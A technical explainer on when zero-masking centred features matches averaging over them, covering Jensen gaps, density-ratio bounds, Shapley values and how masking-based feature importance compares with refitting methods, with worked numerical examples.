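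The method also works when a component takes several inputs. Angelis and colleagues describe NAVAR, a neural network for time series that applies a separate function to the last few values of each candidate cause. Dropping one centred function averages over those past values in the combinations that occur in the data. Setting the values to zero instead evaluates the function as if the series had stayed at its mean.

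Angelis and colleagues object that NAVAR rules out interactions between the causes. They also discuss VarLiNGAM, a stricter method that allows only linear functions, and give two relationships that it cannot capture: the product of two series and the logarithm of their sum. Neither is additive, but the product is affine in each series, so zero-masking one centred series is exact. The logarithm of the sum is not affine in either series, so one has to average over sampled values.

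### Mask several features at once

Even if a model is affine in every feature, zero-masking two features together can give the wrong average. An example is the product x1·x2 from the previous section, with centred features of variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Zero-masking is exact for either feature alone. With both masked, it gives 0, but the correct average is E[X1·X2], the covariance of the two features, which is 0.9.

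The masked features must therefore not multiply each other. Write K for the features that stay known. Zero-masking a group of centred features is exact if the model has the form

f(x) = a(x_K) + b1(x_K)·x1 + b2(x_K)·x2 + …

with one term for each masked feature. The masked features may be correlated in any way, because the average of a sum needs only the mean of each term.

The mismatch for products depends on how one draws the replacement values. Covert and colleagues distinguish two marginal methods. Kernel SHAP takes the values of all masked features from the same row of the data, which preserves their correlations. Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier Shapley-value method, draws each masked feature separately. For the product above, Kernel SHAP gives an average of 0.9 and Quantitative Input Influence gives 0. When a model is affine in each feature and the features are centred, zero-masking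 matches Quantitative Input Influence exactly, because the mean of a product of independently drawn values is the product of their means. It matches Kernel SHAP only if the masked features do not multiply each other or the relevant covariances are zero.

The following table gives the value each column should take to give the average over jointly drawn values, when both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. This requires the model to be linear in the columns.

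| Column | Only x1 masked | x1 and x2 masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | x2 | 0 |
| x1² | 1 | 1 |
| x1·x2 | 0 | r |

A separately centred product column gives the wrong result when only x1 is masked, but the right one when both features are masked. Shapley values require many joint masks, including one that hides every feature, so software that computes them with a single fixed setting for each column will get some of these cases wrong.

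### Why only affine models are always safe

Linearity is sufficient but not necessary for zero-masking a centred feature to match averaging over it. If f(x1, x2) = x1³ + x2 and X1 is symmetric around zero, every positive cube has an equally likely negative counterpart, so the cubes average to zero. Averaging over X1 therefore gives x2, as does zero-masking. The same holds if x1³ is replaced by any other odd function of x1, meaning one that changes sign when its input does, as long as its average exists.

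However, the equality depends on the symmetry, which a mean of zero does not guarantee. Let X1 be 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Its mean is still zero, but its cube averages 8/3 − 2/3 = 2, so the zero-masked prediction is 2 units too low.

Such two-point distributions are enough to prove that affine models are the only ones for which zero-masking is exact under every distribution with mean zero. Fix x2 and define h(x) = f(x, x2) − f(0, x2), so that h(0) = 0. Choose any negative value a and any positive value b. For a variable that takes only these two values to average zero, it must equal a with probability b/(b − a) and b with probability −a/(b − a). If zero-masking is exact, h averages zero too:

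[b/(b − a)]·h(a) + [−a/(b − a)]·h(b) = 0

Multiplying by b − a and rearranging gives

h(a)/a = h(b)/b

This holds for every negative a and every positive b, so h(x)/x equals the same number s for all nonzero x. At x = 0, h is zero by definition. Then f(x, x2) = f(0, x2) + s·x, where s may depend on x2, so f is affine in x. The argument doesn't require f to be continuous.

Pinelis (2008), in *Optimal two-value zero-mean disintegration of zero-mean random variables*, proves that every distribution with mean zero is a mixture of two-point distributions that each have mean zero. In one of his examples, X1 takes the values −1, 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. This distribution is a mixture of a fair choice between −1 and 1 with weight 0.6, the lopsided pair from the example above with weight 0.3, and the constant 0 with weight 0.1. The cube averages 0 on the fair pair and 2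 on the lopsided one, so its overall average is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The entire error of zero-masking therefore comes from the lopsided pair.

An analyst who relies on symmetry must therefore check the shape of the distribution as well as its mean, and recheck both when the data change. If X1 becomes skewed while its mean stays at zero, zero-masking remains exact for an affine model but can fail for a model that cubes X1.

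## Bound the error of the masked prediction

A masked prediction can differ from its target for two reasons. The first is estimation error, the difference between the fitted model f and the regression function m. The second is the substitution gap, the difference between f's prediction with the feature set to zero and its average prediction over the feature. Each error needs its own bound, because a perfect model can have a large substitution gap and a badly fitted linear model can have none.

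Jensen's inequality helps with both. It applies to convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards, so that a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below it. As Mishra (2026), in *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian*, states it, a convex function φ of a random variable X satisfies

φ(E[X]) ≤ E[φ(X)]

For a convex function φ, the value at the average of X is at most the average of φ(X). For a concave function, which curves downwards, the inequality reverses. Taking φ to be the square function and X to be the model's error bounds the estimation error after averaging. Taking φ to be the model itself and X to be the masked feature gives the direction of the substitution gap.

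### The argument in Appendix F

The model's error at one point is d(x1, x2) = f(x1, x2) − m(x1, x2). Suppose that with x2 fixed, the error is 3 for half the values of X1 and −1 for the other half. The average error is 1, and its square is 1. The average squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Errors of opposite sign cancel in the average, so the square of the average can't exceed the average of the squares.

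Angelis and colleagues use this fact in Appendix F of their paper to explain why zero-masking is reasonable in their causal test. With x2 standing for all the unmasked features, the argument runs as follows:

1. The estimation error is at most ε. In other words, the root-mean-square (RMS) of d over the data distribution is at most ε.
2. Masking X1 means comparing the average of f over X1 with the average of m over X1.
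3. For any fixed x2, Jensen's inequality gives (E_X1[d(X1, x2)])² ≤ E_X1[d(X1, x2)²].
4. Averaging both sides over X2 turns the right-hand side into the mean squared error of the full model, which is at most ε². The averaged model is therefore within ε of the averaged regression function.
5. One could compute the averaged model from samples of X1. For a linear model, however, it is enough to evaluate f at E[X1], which is zero after centring.

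The first four steps bound the error of the averaged model. The zero-masked prediction appears only in step 5, and only for linear models.

Without linearity, a small ε doesn't bound f(0, x2). Suppose X1 is continuous and we add 100 to f wherever x1 is exactly zero. That value has probability zero, so ε and the averaged model don't change, but every zero-masked prediction rises by 100. *Causal Density Functions* (2026) describes the same obstacle in terms of densities. Fixing a continuous variable at one value commonly produces a distribution that has no density ratio to the observed one, so reweighting the data can't reproduce it. A trained network would have a narrow spike instead of a single altered point, but a narrow enough spike would also barely change ε.

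### The hidden independence assumption

The appendix uses E_X1 for the average and doesn't specify whether X1 follows its marginal distribution or its conditional distribution given x2, but Step 3 holds for both.

Step 4 holds for the conditional distribution because, by the law of total expectation, averaging E[d² | X2 = x2] over X2 gives the overall mean squared error. With the marginal distribution, step 4 instead gives the average of d² over shuffled pairs, in which x1 and x2 come from different cases. This average equals the mean squared error if the features are independent, but it can be much larger if they aren't, because the shuffled pairs include combinations that were rare or absent in the training data.

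Step 5 requires averaging over the marginal distribution of X1. A linear model's conditional average is its value at E[X1 | X2 = x2], which may be far from the overall mean of X1. Step 5 can therefore fail if the average is conditional, and step 4 can fail if it is marginal. The whole argument is valid if X1 and X2 are independent. For a linear model, it is enough that X1 has mean zero at every value of X2. The appendix states neither condition, and Angelis and colleagues designed their method for potential causes that may be correlated.

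### An accurate model with a bad marginal average

The two normal features in the running example have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Let the regression function be m = x1 + x2, and suppose training produced the model f = 2·x1. Leaving out x2 loses little accuracy because x1 is usually close to it. The model's error is x1 − x2, which has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so the estimation error is √0.2 ≈ 0.447. If the outcome contains no noise, the model explains about 95% of its variance.

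| Average over X1 | Fitted model | Regression function | RMS distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2·x1 | x1 + x2 | 0.447 |
| Conditional | 1.8·x2 | 1.9·x2 | 0.1 |
| Marginal | 0 | x2 | 1 |

Conditional averaging brings the two functions closer together, as step 4 implies, but marginal averaging more than doubles the distance between them. Zero-masking this model gives 0, which is its marginal average, so the substitution gap is zero and the whole error of 1 comes from the fit.

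Multiplying ε by any fixed constant wouldn't make the step valid. At correlation r, this model's estimation error is √(2(1 − r)), which shrinks towards zero as r approaches 1, while the marginal averages stay 1 apart.

*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos et al., 2021) studies a family of models, (1 + α)·x1 + (1 − α)·x2 + x3, that contains nearly the same example. When x1 and x2 are almost identical, every α between 0 and 1 gives almost the same predictions. The marginal Shapley values of the first two features are (1 + α)·x1 and (1 − α)·x2, so they depend on which α training happens to find, while the conditional values barely change with α.

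They also construct a more extreme case, in which x1 and x2 are each a shared standard normal signal plus separate noise with standard deviation δ. With δ = 0.01, the function (x1 − x2)/√δ has an RMS of only 0.14 on the data, but its marginal average over X1 is −10·x2. Adding this function to a perfect model would create an estimation error of 0.14 but shift the model's marginal average by about 10.

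Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the conditional Shapley values of two models differ by no more than the models' predictions do, measured by RMS on the data. Marginal values have no such guarantee when features are dependent. They point out that this matters to organisations that periodically retrain their models, because a new model can predict as well as the old one yet have very different marginal explanations.

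### Repair the bound with a density ratio

To make step 4 work for the marginal average, one has to account for the shuffled pairs. Define the ratio

w(x1, x2) = p1(x1)·p2(x2) / p(x1, x2)

where p1 and p2 are the densities of the separate features and p is their joint density. The ratio compares how often a pair of values would occur if the features were independent with how often it does occur. Weighting the squared errors by w turns an average over real cases into an average over shuffled pairs, so

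E[(E_X1[d(X1, X2)])²] ≤ E[w(X1, X2)·d(X1, X2)²]

where the inner average on the left uses the marginal distribution of X1. If w never exceeds a number C, the right-hand side is at most C·ε², and the marginal averages of f and m are within √C·ε of each other.

Suppose two yes/no features are each "yes" half the time and agree in 90% of cases. Each of the two mismatched combinations then has probability 5%, compared with 25% if the features were independent. C is therefore 25/5 = 5, and the estimation error can grow by a factor of at most √5 ≈ 2.24. If the features always agree, the mismatched combinations never occur and no finite C exists. A model that is off by 10 at (1, 0) and correct everywhere else then has an estimation error of zero, but its marginal average over X1 is off by 5 when x2 = 0.

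For two normal features, the ratio has no upper limit unless their correlation is zero, so the general bound for the running example is infinite. At r = 0.9, the ratio is 0.44 at the origin, about 2,200 at (0, 2), and about 3,500 at (1, −1). The point (0, 2) is the zero-masked input when x2 = 2. Miroshnikov and colleagues trace the instability of marginal explanations to a similar ratio, the probability of a rectangle of feature values under independence divided by its actual probability.

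A finite bound is still possible if the functions are simple enough. If f and m are both linear in two standardised features with correlation r, their marginal averages over X1 differ by at most

ε / √(1 − r²)

In the counterexample, the bound is 0.447/0.436 = 1.03, just above the actual distance of 1. At r = 0.5, the estimation error can grow by at most 15%. A linear fit to a linear relationship is therefore reliable at moderate correlations, but a flexible model has no such guarantee.

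### How curvature creates the substitution gap

Even a model that equals the regression function can have a substitution gap. For a centred feature and the marginal average, the gap is

gap(x2) = E[f(X1, x2)] − f(0, x2)

This is the Jensen gap of f as a function of x1, with x2 fixed. If f is convex in x1, the gap is zero or positive, so the masked prediction is too low or exact. If f is concave in x1, the masked prediction is too high or exact. If f is convex in some places and concave in others, the gap can have either sign.

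Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size. *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (2022) notes that convexity alone only places the gap between zero and infinity. *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (2017) adds that equality requires a linear function or a variable with no variance, so a curved convex model always has some gap when its input varies.

To estimate the size, approximate f near zero by a parabola:

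f(x1, x2) ≈ f(0, x2) + f′(0, x2)·x1 + ½·f″(0, x2)·x1²

Here f′ is the slope in x1, and f″, the second derivative, is the rate at which that slope changes. On averaging over X1, the middle term disappears because X1 has mean zero, and x1² becomes the variance σ². This leaves

gap ≈ ½·f″(0, x2)·σ²

The gap grows with the square of the feature's spread, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples it.

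Mishra proves a bound of the same form, which he describes as well known. If f″ lies between L and U over the feature's whole range, the gap lies between L·σ²/2 and U·σ²/2. The masked prediction is therefore off by at most K·σ²/2, where K is the largest absolute value of f″. He also shows that the parabola approximation is off by at most one sixth of the largest absolute third derivative times the average of |X1|³.

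The following table applies the approximation to four models. The quadratic one is f = x1 + 0.5·x1² + x2 at x2 = 0.

| Prediction | Distribution of X1 | Average | Zero-masked | Gap | ½·f″(0)·σ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 + 0.5·x1² + x2 | Standard normal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| exp(x1) | Standard normal | 1.649 | 1 | 0.649 | 0.5 |
| max(0, x1) | Standard normal | 0.399 | 0 | 0.399 | Undefined |
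| Probability at log-odds 2 + x1 | −2 or +2, equally likely | 0.741 | 0.881 | −0.140 | −0.160 |

The quadratic model's second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the approximation is exact and the gap is 0.5 at every x2.

The exponential's second derivative increases with x1, so an estimate based on f″(0) understates the gap. The second derivative also has no upper limit, so the bound K·σ²/2 is infinite. Mishra extends the expansion to the fourth power, adding terms for the skewness of the distribution and the weight of its tails. For a standard normal feature, the skewness term is zero and the tail term adds 0.125, which brings the estimate to 0.625. *Tight Bounds for Jensen's Gap with Applications to Variational Inference* (2025) also uses higher moments to tighten bounds on the gap. If the feature stays within known limits, the method in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series*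 can calculate an interval for the gap by bounding the function between polynomials.

### Kinks and jumps

The third model in the table, max(0, x1), is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). Its slope is 0 below zero and 1 above zero, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Automatic differentiation software may return zero there too, and the curvature formula would then wrongly give a gap of zero.

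Splitting the function into x1/2 + |x1|/2 gives the correct gap. The linear term contributes nothing, so the gap is half the mean of |X1|, which is 0.798/2 = 0.399 for a standard normal feature.

*Bounds on the Jensen Gap, and Implications for Mean-Concentrated Distributions* (2017) gives an upper bound on the gap that doesn't require the function to be convex or have a second derivative. In the simplest case, the bound is the steepest slope of any line from the graph's point at zero to another point on the graph, multiplied by the feature's average absolute value. For the ReLU, this gives 0.798, twice the true gap.

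The effect of the kink depends on the other features. For max(0, x1 + x2), the gap is 0.399 when x2 = 0 but only 0.0004 when x2 = 3, because almost every value of X1 then falls on the sloping part. The average gap over a whole data set can therefore be small even if the gap is large in a few cases.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, needed second derivatives for random forests, whose predictions change in jumps. They replaced the derivatives with differences over large steps, usually one standard deviation of the feature. Putting such a difference into the curvature formula gives

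gap ≈ ½·[f(σ, x2) + f(−σ, x2)] − f(0, x2)

For the ReLU, this estimate is 0.5, reasonably close to the true gap of 0.399. But for a tree whose prediction jumps from 0 to 1 at x1 = 1.5, the estimate is 0 and the true gap is 0.067, because neither step reaches the jump. The formula is a quick first check, and an analyst who needs the gap itself can estimate it by sampling.

### Curvature when the target is a conditional average

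To approximate the conditional average, analysts usually replace x1 with its expected value given x2. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) prove in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* that the resulting gap lies between half the smallest and half the largest curvature of the function, each multiplied by the variance that remains in X1 once x2 is known. They conclude that this substitution works well unless the function curves strongly in a direction where the known features predict the missing ones poorly.

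With the quadratic model and correlation 0.9, the remaining variance of x1 is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.095. When x2 = 2, the expected value of x1 is 1.8. The conditional average is then 5.515, the shortcut gives 5.42, and zero-masking gives 2. Most of the zero-masking error comes from setting x1 to 0 instead of 1.8, and only 0.095 comes from the model's curvature.

Le Morvan and colleagues also bound the accuracy lost to this gap. When the shortcut is applied to the true regression function, its mean squared error exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most (curvature × remaining variance)²/4. This bound is 0.19²/4 = 0.009 here and zero for a linear function. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) gives the limiting case of two identical features, where no variance remains and the shortcut is exact even for a squared term. Adding noise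 to one of the two features makes the shortcut inexact.

According to a lemma in *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties* (2017), the gap from masking a block of features lies between the smallest and largest curvatures over all directions, each multiplied by half the sum of the features' variances. For example, the product x1·x2 has curvatures from −1 to 1, so if both features have variance 1, the marginal gap from masking both lies between −1 and 1. At correlation 0.9 the actual gap is 0.9, which is close to the upper bound.

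### Choose the output scale before masking

The last model in the table is the logistic regression from the previous section, for which zero-masking is exact on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale. The second derivative of the probability with respect to the log-odds never exceeds 0.096 in absolute value, so zero-masking misstates the average probability by at most 0.048 times the variance of the masked feature's contribution to the log-odds. If that variance is 4, the error is at most 0.19.

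In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) work out the direction of this gap for normally distributed log-odds. If the log-odds average above zero, most cases lie on the concave part of the curve, so the average probability is lower than the probability at the average log-odds. If they average exactly zero, the effects of the concave and convex halves cancel and both probabilities are 0.5. The gap is therefore likely to matter for models of rare or very common outcomes, whose average log-odds are far from zero.

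They also consider a third scale, the yes/no decision made by comparing the log-odds with a threshold. If X1 is normal with variance 4 and the threshold is zero, the decision for the model with log-odds 2 + x1 is yes in 84% of cases. After zero-masking, it is always yes. The scale also affects Shapley values. Kumar and Chandran find that when two independent features are both at their means and the average log-odds are positive, both features have a Shapley value of zero on the log-odds scale but a positive one on the other two. Learning a feature's value removes uncertainty, which changes the average probability even when the average log-odds stay the same.

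The average log-odds can be the wrong target, even though using log-odds removes the substitution gap when the model is logistic. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measure how much one item in a credit record adds to the evidence about default. They use the same two log-odds as the example here, 0 and 4, to show that the order of operations matters. Averaging the log-odds directly gives 2, while averaging the probabilities and then converting to log-odds gives 1.05.

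The law of total expectation applies to probabilities because a probability is the expected value of an outcome coded as 0 or 1. When x1 is ignored, 74.1% of cases have the outcome, so a model refitted without x1 should predict log-odds of 1.05. Zero-masking gives log-odds of 2 instead, even though the original model is correct, x1 is centred and no other feature is correlated with it.

Log-odds do have an advantage when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studies language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. It describes a case in which two cues support the same answer and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8. The probability drops only from 0.989 to 0.943, which makes the cue look unimportant when measured by probability.

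Delaunay compared Kernel SHAP on probabilities and log-odds. Using log-odds did not consistently help on natural text. On artificial rules with near-certain answers, it was better at detecting that either of two cues was sufficient, but worse at detecting that both were necessary. The log-odds version also needs an arbitrary cut-off, since log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1. Delaunay limited probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999.

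An analyst should choose the scale that suits the question, then check the gap between the masked and averaged predictions on that scale. A bank that reports expected default rates needs average probabilities, while someone tracing how evidence adds up in a logistic model needs log-odds.

### Combine the two errors

The triangle inequality states that the direct distance between two points is at most the length of any detour. It joins the estimation error and the substitution gap into one bound. Write A_f(x2) and A_m(x2) for the marginal averages of the fitted model and the regression function over X1, and ‖·‖ for the RMS over cases. The detour from the masked prediction to A_m passes through A_f:

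‖f(0, X2) − A_m(X2)‖ ≤ ‖f(0, X2) − A_f(X2)‖ + ‖A_f(X2) − A_m(X2)‖ ≤ K·σ²/2 + √C·ε

The first term is the substitution gap, and the second is the estimation error, enlarged by the density ratio. When the features are independent, C is 1. If ε is 0.2, K is 1 and σ² is 1 as well, the masked prediction is within 0.7 of its target. The substitution gap contributes 0.5 to this bound and the estimation error contributes 0.2. More training data could remove only the estimation error.

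If the target is a refit, the detour should pass through the conditional average of the fitted model instead:

‖f(0, X2) − E[Y | X2]‖ ≤ ‖f(0, X2) − E[f(X1, X2) | X2]‖ + ε

This version doesn't need the density ratio, because conditional averaging never increases the estimation error. Correlation now affects the first term, which is at most S·|r| + K·(1 − r²)/2 for two standard normal features and a model whose slope in x1 never exceeds S in size. As the correlation rises, the curvature part shrinks, but the error from using zero instead of the expected value grows. In the counterexample, S is 2 and K is 0, so the bound is 1.8 + 0.447 = 2.25. The actual distance between the masked prediction, 0, and the refit target, 1.9·x2, is 1.9.

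The marginal substitution gap is the easiest term to estimate from data. It depends only on the fitted model and the distribution of the features, so unlabelled data are enough. Estimating the conditional gap does not require outcomes either, but it requires a way to sample X1 given x2. The curvature limit K is easy to derive if the model has an explicit formula. For a black-box model, a search over inputs can miss a sharp bend, so the largest curvature it finds is only a lower bound on K.

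The estimation error is harder to measure, because nobody observes the regression function. On held-out data from the same distribution, the expected squared prediction error is

E[(Y − f(X1, X2))²] = ε² + noise variance

where the noise is whatever part of the outcome the features can't predict. If the outcome in the counterexample has a noise variance of 1, the test error is 1.2. An analyst who doesn't know the noise variance can conclude only that ε is at most √1.2 = 1.10, although it is actually 0.447. Repeated measurements of the outcome at the same feature values would give an estimate of the noise and so a tighter limit.

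The ratio limit C is the least dependable term. It can be estimated by counting combinations when there are a few yes/no features, but continuous features require density estimates. *Causal Density Functions* reports that a method that estimates two densities and divides them fails substantially when the distributions overlap weakly. The largest ratio in a finite sample is always finite, so it can look reassuring even for correlated normal features, where the true limit is infinite. If the features are clearly correlated and the target is a refit, the conditional bound is a better choice.

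## Turn masked predictions into importance scores

An importance score compares a model's behaviour with and without a feature. For a single prediction, the simplest score is f(x1, x2) − f(0, x2), the drop in the prediction when x1 is set to zero. For a whole data set, the usual score is loss-based importance, the rise in the model's average error. In a linear model with centred features, the drop equals a standard Shapley value, however correlated the features are. But the rise in error can be several times larger than the accuracy lost by refitting the model without the feature.

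### Shapley values for a single prediction

Removing features one at a time can count the same effect twice. In the model f = x1·x2, if both features equal 2, the prediction is 4. Setting either feature to zero removes the entire prediction, so each feature gets a score of 4. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known.

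Let v(S) be the prediction from the features in a set S, with the others masked in whichever way the analyst has chosen. For M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ [|S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Two features have only two possible orders, so

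φ1 = ½·[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

where v(∅) is the prediction with every feature masked. For the product above, masking with zeros gives φ1 = ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(4 − 0) = 2. The other feature also gets 2, and the two scores add up to the prediction.

Shapley values are the only scores that have all four properties listed by Aas and colleagues. The scores add up to the difference between the full prediction and v(∅). Two features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores, and a feature that never contributes anything gets zero. If two functions v are added, each feature's score for the sum is the sum of its scores for the two functions. These properties hold for any v, so they don't determine how to mask a feature.

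For a linear model with centred features, zero-masking feature i lowers the prediction by wi·xi, where wi is the feature's slope and xi is its value. The drop is the same whichever other features are already masked, so the Shapley value, which averages these drops, is also wi·xi. Gradient × input gives the same score. With a slope of 3 and a value of 2, all three scores are 6.

For centred features, this is the formula Lundberg and Lee give for independent features in Corollary 1 of the SHAP paper. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that marginal Shapley values follow the same formula when features are correlated.

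The three scores can differ when the model multiplies features together. For f = x1·x2 with both features equal to 2, the drop and gradient × input are both 4, while the Shapley value based on zeros is 2. If the features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the marginal average with both masked is 0.9, whereas zero-masking both gives 0. The marginal Shapley value is then ½·(0 − 0.9) + ½·(4 − 0) = 1.55.

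Chen and colleagues compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value, set up to ten of them to their means in that order, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. As in the experiment by Janzing and colleagues, the benchmark guaranteed this result, because the model is linear in the log-odds and setting a feature to its mean therefore lowers the log-odds by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value.

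### Credit for a feature the model ignores

In the earlier example f = x2, with standardised features at correlation 0.9, the Shapley value of the unused feature x1 depends on four predictions:

| Known features | Marginal average | Conditional average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0 | 0.9·x1 |
| x2 | x2 | x2 |
| Both | x2 | x2 |

With marginal averages, φ1 = ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(x2 − x2) = 0. With conditional averages, φ1 = ½·(0.9·x1 − 0) + ½·(x2 − x2) = 0.45·x1. Zero-masking produces the same four predictions as the marginal average, so it also gives x1 an importance score of 0.

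In a typical case with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.8, each feature gets a conditional value of 0.9, although the model uses only x2. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a survey of Shapley methods, gives a similar example of a linear model with three features, in which an unused feature gets as much conditional credit as a used one.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They computed Shapley values for those features and for body mass index, which the model didn't use. Body mass index had a marginal value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, and adding it to the conditional explanation reduced the importance of the other features. Conditional scores can therefore depend on which features an analyst chooses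 to explain, even when the model stays the same. Sarpong and Commey endorse a recommendation that papers state which version of Shapley values they compute.

### Why masking overstates the loss

Loss-based importance uses the model's error instead of its prediction. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) distinguish between how much predictive power a particular model gets from a feature and how much the best possible model could get. Mean substitution measures how much one model's error rises. Refitting without the feature estimates how much accuracy the best possible model would lose.

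For squared error, one can calculate how far apart these two quantities are. Write g(x2) for the refit target E[Y | X2 = x2], and split the error of the zero-masked prediction into two parts:

Y − f(0, X2) = [Y − g(X2)] + [g(X2) − f(0, X2)]

Squaring the right-hand side produces two squares and a cross term. For any fixed x2, the second bracket is a constant and the first averages zero, so the cross term averages zero too. This leaves

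E[(Y − f(0, X2))²] = E[(Y − g(X2))²] + E[(g(X2) − f(0, X2))²]

The masked model's loss is the lowest loss any model can achieve without X1, plus the squared distance between the masked prediction and the refit target. Subtracting the full model's loss from both sides turns the losses into importance scores. When both scores use the same full model as the baseline, masking therefore never understates how much removing a feature increases the population loss, and it overstates the increase whenever the masked prediction differs from the refit target.

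In the running example at correlation 0.9, the full model has no error. Zero-masking x1 gives a loss of 1, while the best model without x1 has a loss of 0.19. The difference, 0.81, is the mean squared distance between the masked model's prediction, x2, and the best model's prediction, 1.9·x2.

The inequality also holds for other losses, because the masked model is one of the models that don't use x1, and the best of those models does at least as well as the masked one. The exact split into two squares holds only for squared error.

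However, an inaccurate full model can hide a feature's importance. Suppose training produced f = 2·x2 in the running example. Zero-masking x1 then changes nothing and gives it a score of 0, although the best possible model's loss would rise by 0.19 without it. The fitted model's squared estimation error is 0.20, and the squared distance from its masked prediction to the refit target is 0.01, so the score is 0.19 + 0.01 − 0.20 = 0. Refitting also introduces errors, and on a small data set a refitted model can have a higher loss than the masked one.

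### The size of the overstatement in a linear model

Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, calculate the difference for linear models with normally distributed features of mean zero. They call mean substitution "dropout", and with these features it is the same as zero-masking. Let s² be the variance of feature j and p the part of that variance that a linear regression on the other features can predict. Let u be the feature minus its predicted value, so that u has variance s² − p. In this notation, their Proposition 3.2 is

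masking score − refit score = p·Cov(u, Y)² / (s² − p)²

The ratio Cov(u, Y)/(s² − p) is the feature's coefficient βj in the best linear model, so the difference is βj²·p. If the true relationship is linear, the two scores are

- masking: βj²·s²
- refitting: βj²·(s² − p)

Masking gives a score equal to the feature's squared coefficient times its variance, whereas refitting uses only the variance that the other features can't predict. In the running example, the coefficient and variance are both 1 and the other feature predicts 0.81 of the variance, so masking gives a score of 1 and refitting gives 0.19.

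For two features with equal variance σ², Gao and colleagues' Example 3.1 gives a refit score of β1²·(1 − ρ²)·σ². The example introduces ρ as the covariance, but the formula is right only if ρ is the correlation. With variances of 4, a covariance of 2 and a coefficient of 1, the correlation is 0.5 and the score is 3. Using the covariance as ρ would give −12.

The ratio of the masking score to the refit score is

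s² / (s² − p) = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features predict. This is the variance inflation factor of ordinary regression, which measures how much correlation among features increases the uncertainty of an estimated coefficient. With two features, the factor is 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99.

The inflation factor can be large even when every pairwise correlation is small. If a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with each of ten mutually independent features, those ten together predict 90% of its variance, and masking overstates its importance tenfold. For an accurate linear model, the analyst can regress the feature on the others to find the inflation factor, then divide the masking score by it to get the refit score.

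The refit score can mislead too, because it shrinks when other features carry the same information. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) call this "correlation distortion" in *Feature Importance*. A feature with an exact copy in the data gets a refit score of zero, however strongly the outcome depends on it. A user could wrongly conclude that the outcome doesn't depend on the feature.

Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing the refit score by the variance left in the feature, s² − p, which gives βj² in a linear model. Dividing the masking score by the feature's whole variance, s², also gives βj². Before this division, the two scores for an accurate linear model differ only in the variance that multiplies βj². The normalised refit score often reduces correlation distortion in nonlinear models too, but doesn't generally eliminate it.

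Curvature can inflate a masking score even when features are independent. Zheng and Raskutti (2025) show in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* that in an additive model, the score from mean substitution is the variance of the feature's component plus the square of its substitution gap. If the component is 2·x1² and x1 is standard normal, the variance is 8 and the gap is 2, so the masking score is 12. The refit score is 8 if the features are independent.

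### Mean substitution and two methods that refit

Zheng and Raskutti compare mean substitution with leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which refits the model without the feature, and with the generalised covariance measure (GCM). GCM fits two models on the other features, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the masked feature. It then multiplies the two models' errors for each case and averages the products. If the average isn't zero, the part of the feature that the others can't predict helps to predict the outcome. In a linear model, the expected average is βj·(s² − p).

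The three scores have different scales, so Zheng and Raskutti divide each score's standard deviation by its mean and call the result relative variability. They prove that GCM has lower relative variability than LOCO in any linear model with noise, whatever the correlation. In the running example with a noise variance of 1, LOCO would need about 3.2 times as many cases as GCM to reach the same relative precision. For normal features, this multiple approaches 1 as the noise disappears and 4 as the noise dominates.

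They also prove that, in large samples, mean substitution has at least as large a variance as LOCO under the conditions of their theorems. They describe both as unbiased estimators of a feature's predictive ability, but the formulas in their supplement give them different means when features are correlated. A comparison of raw variances then says little about precision. Applied to the running example with a noise variance of 1 and n cases, their formulas give:

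| Method | Mean score | n × variance | n × variance / mean² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean substitution | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0.83 | 23.1 |
| GCM | 0.19 | 0.26 | 7.3 |

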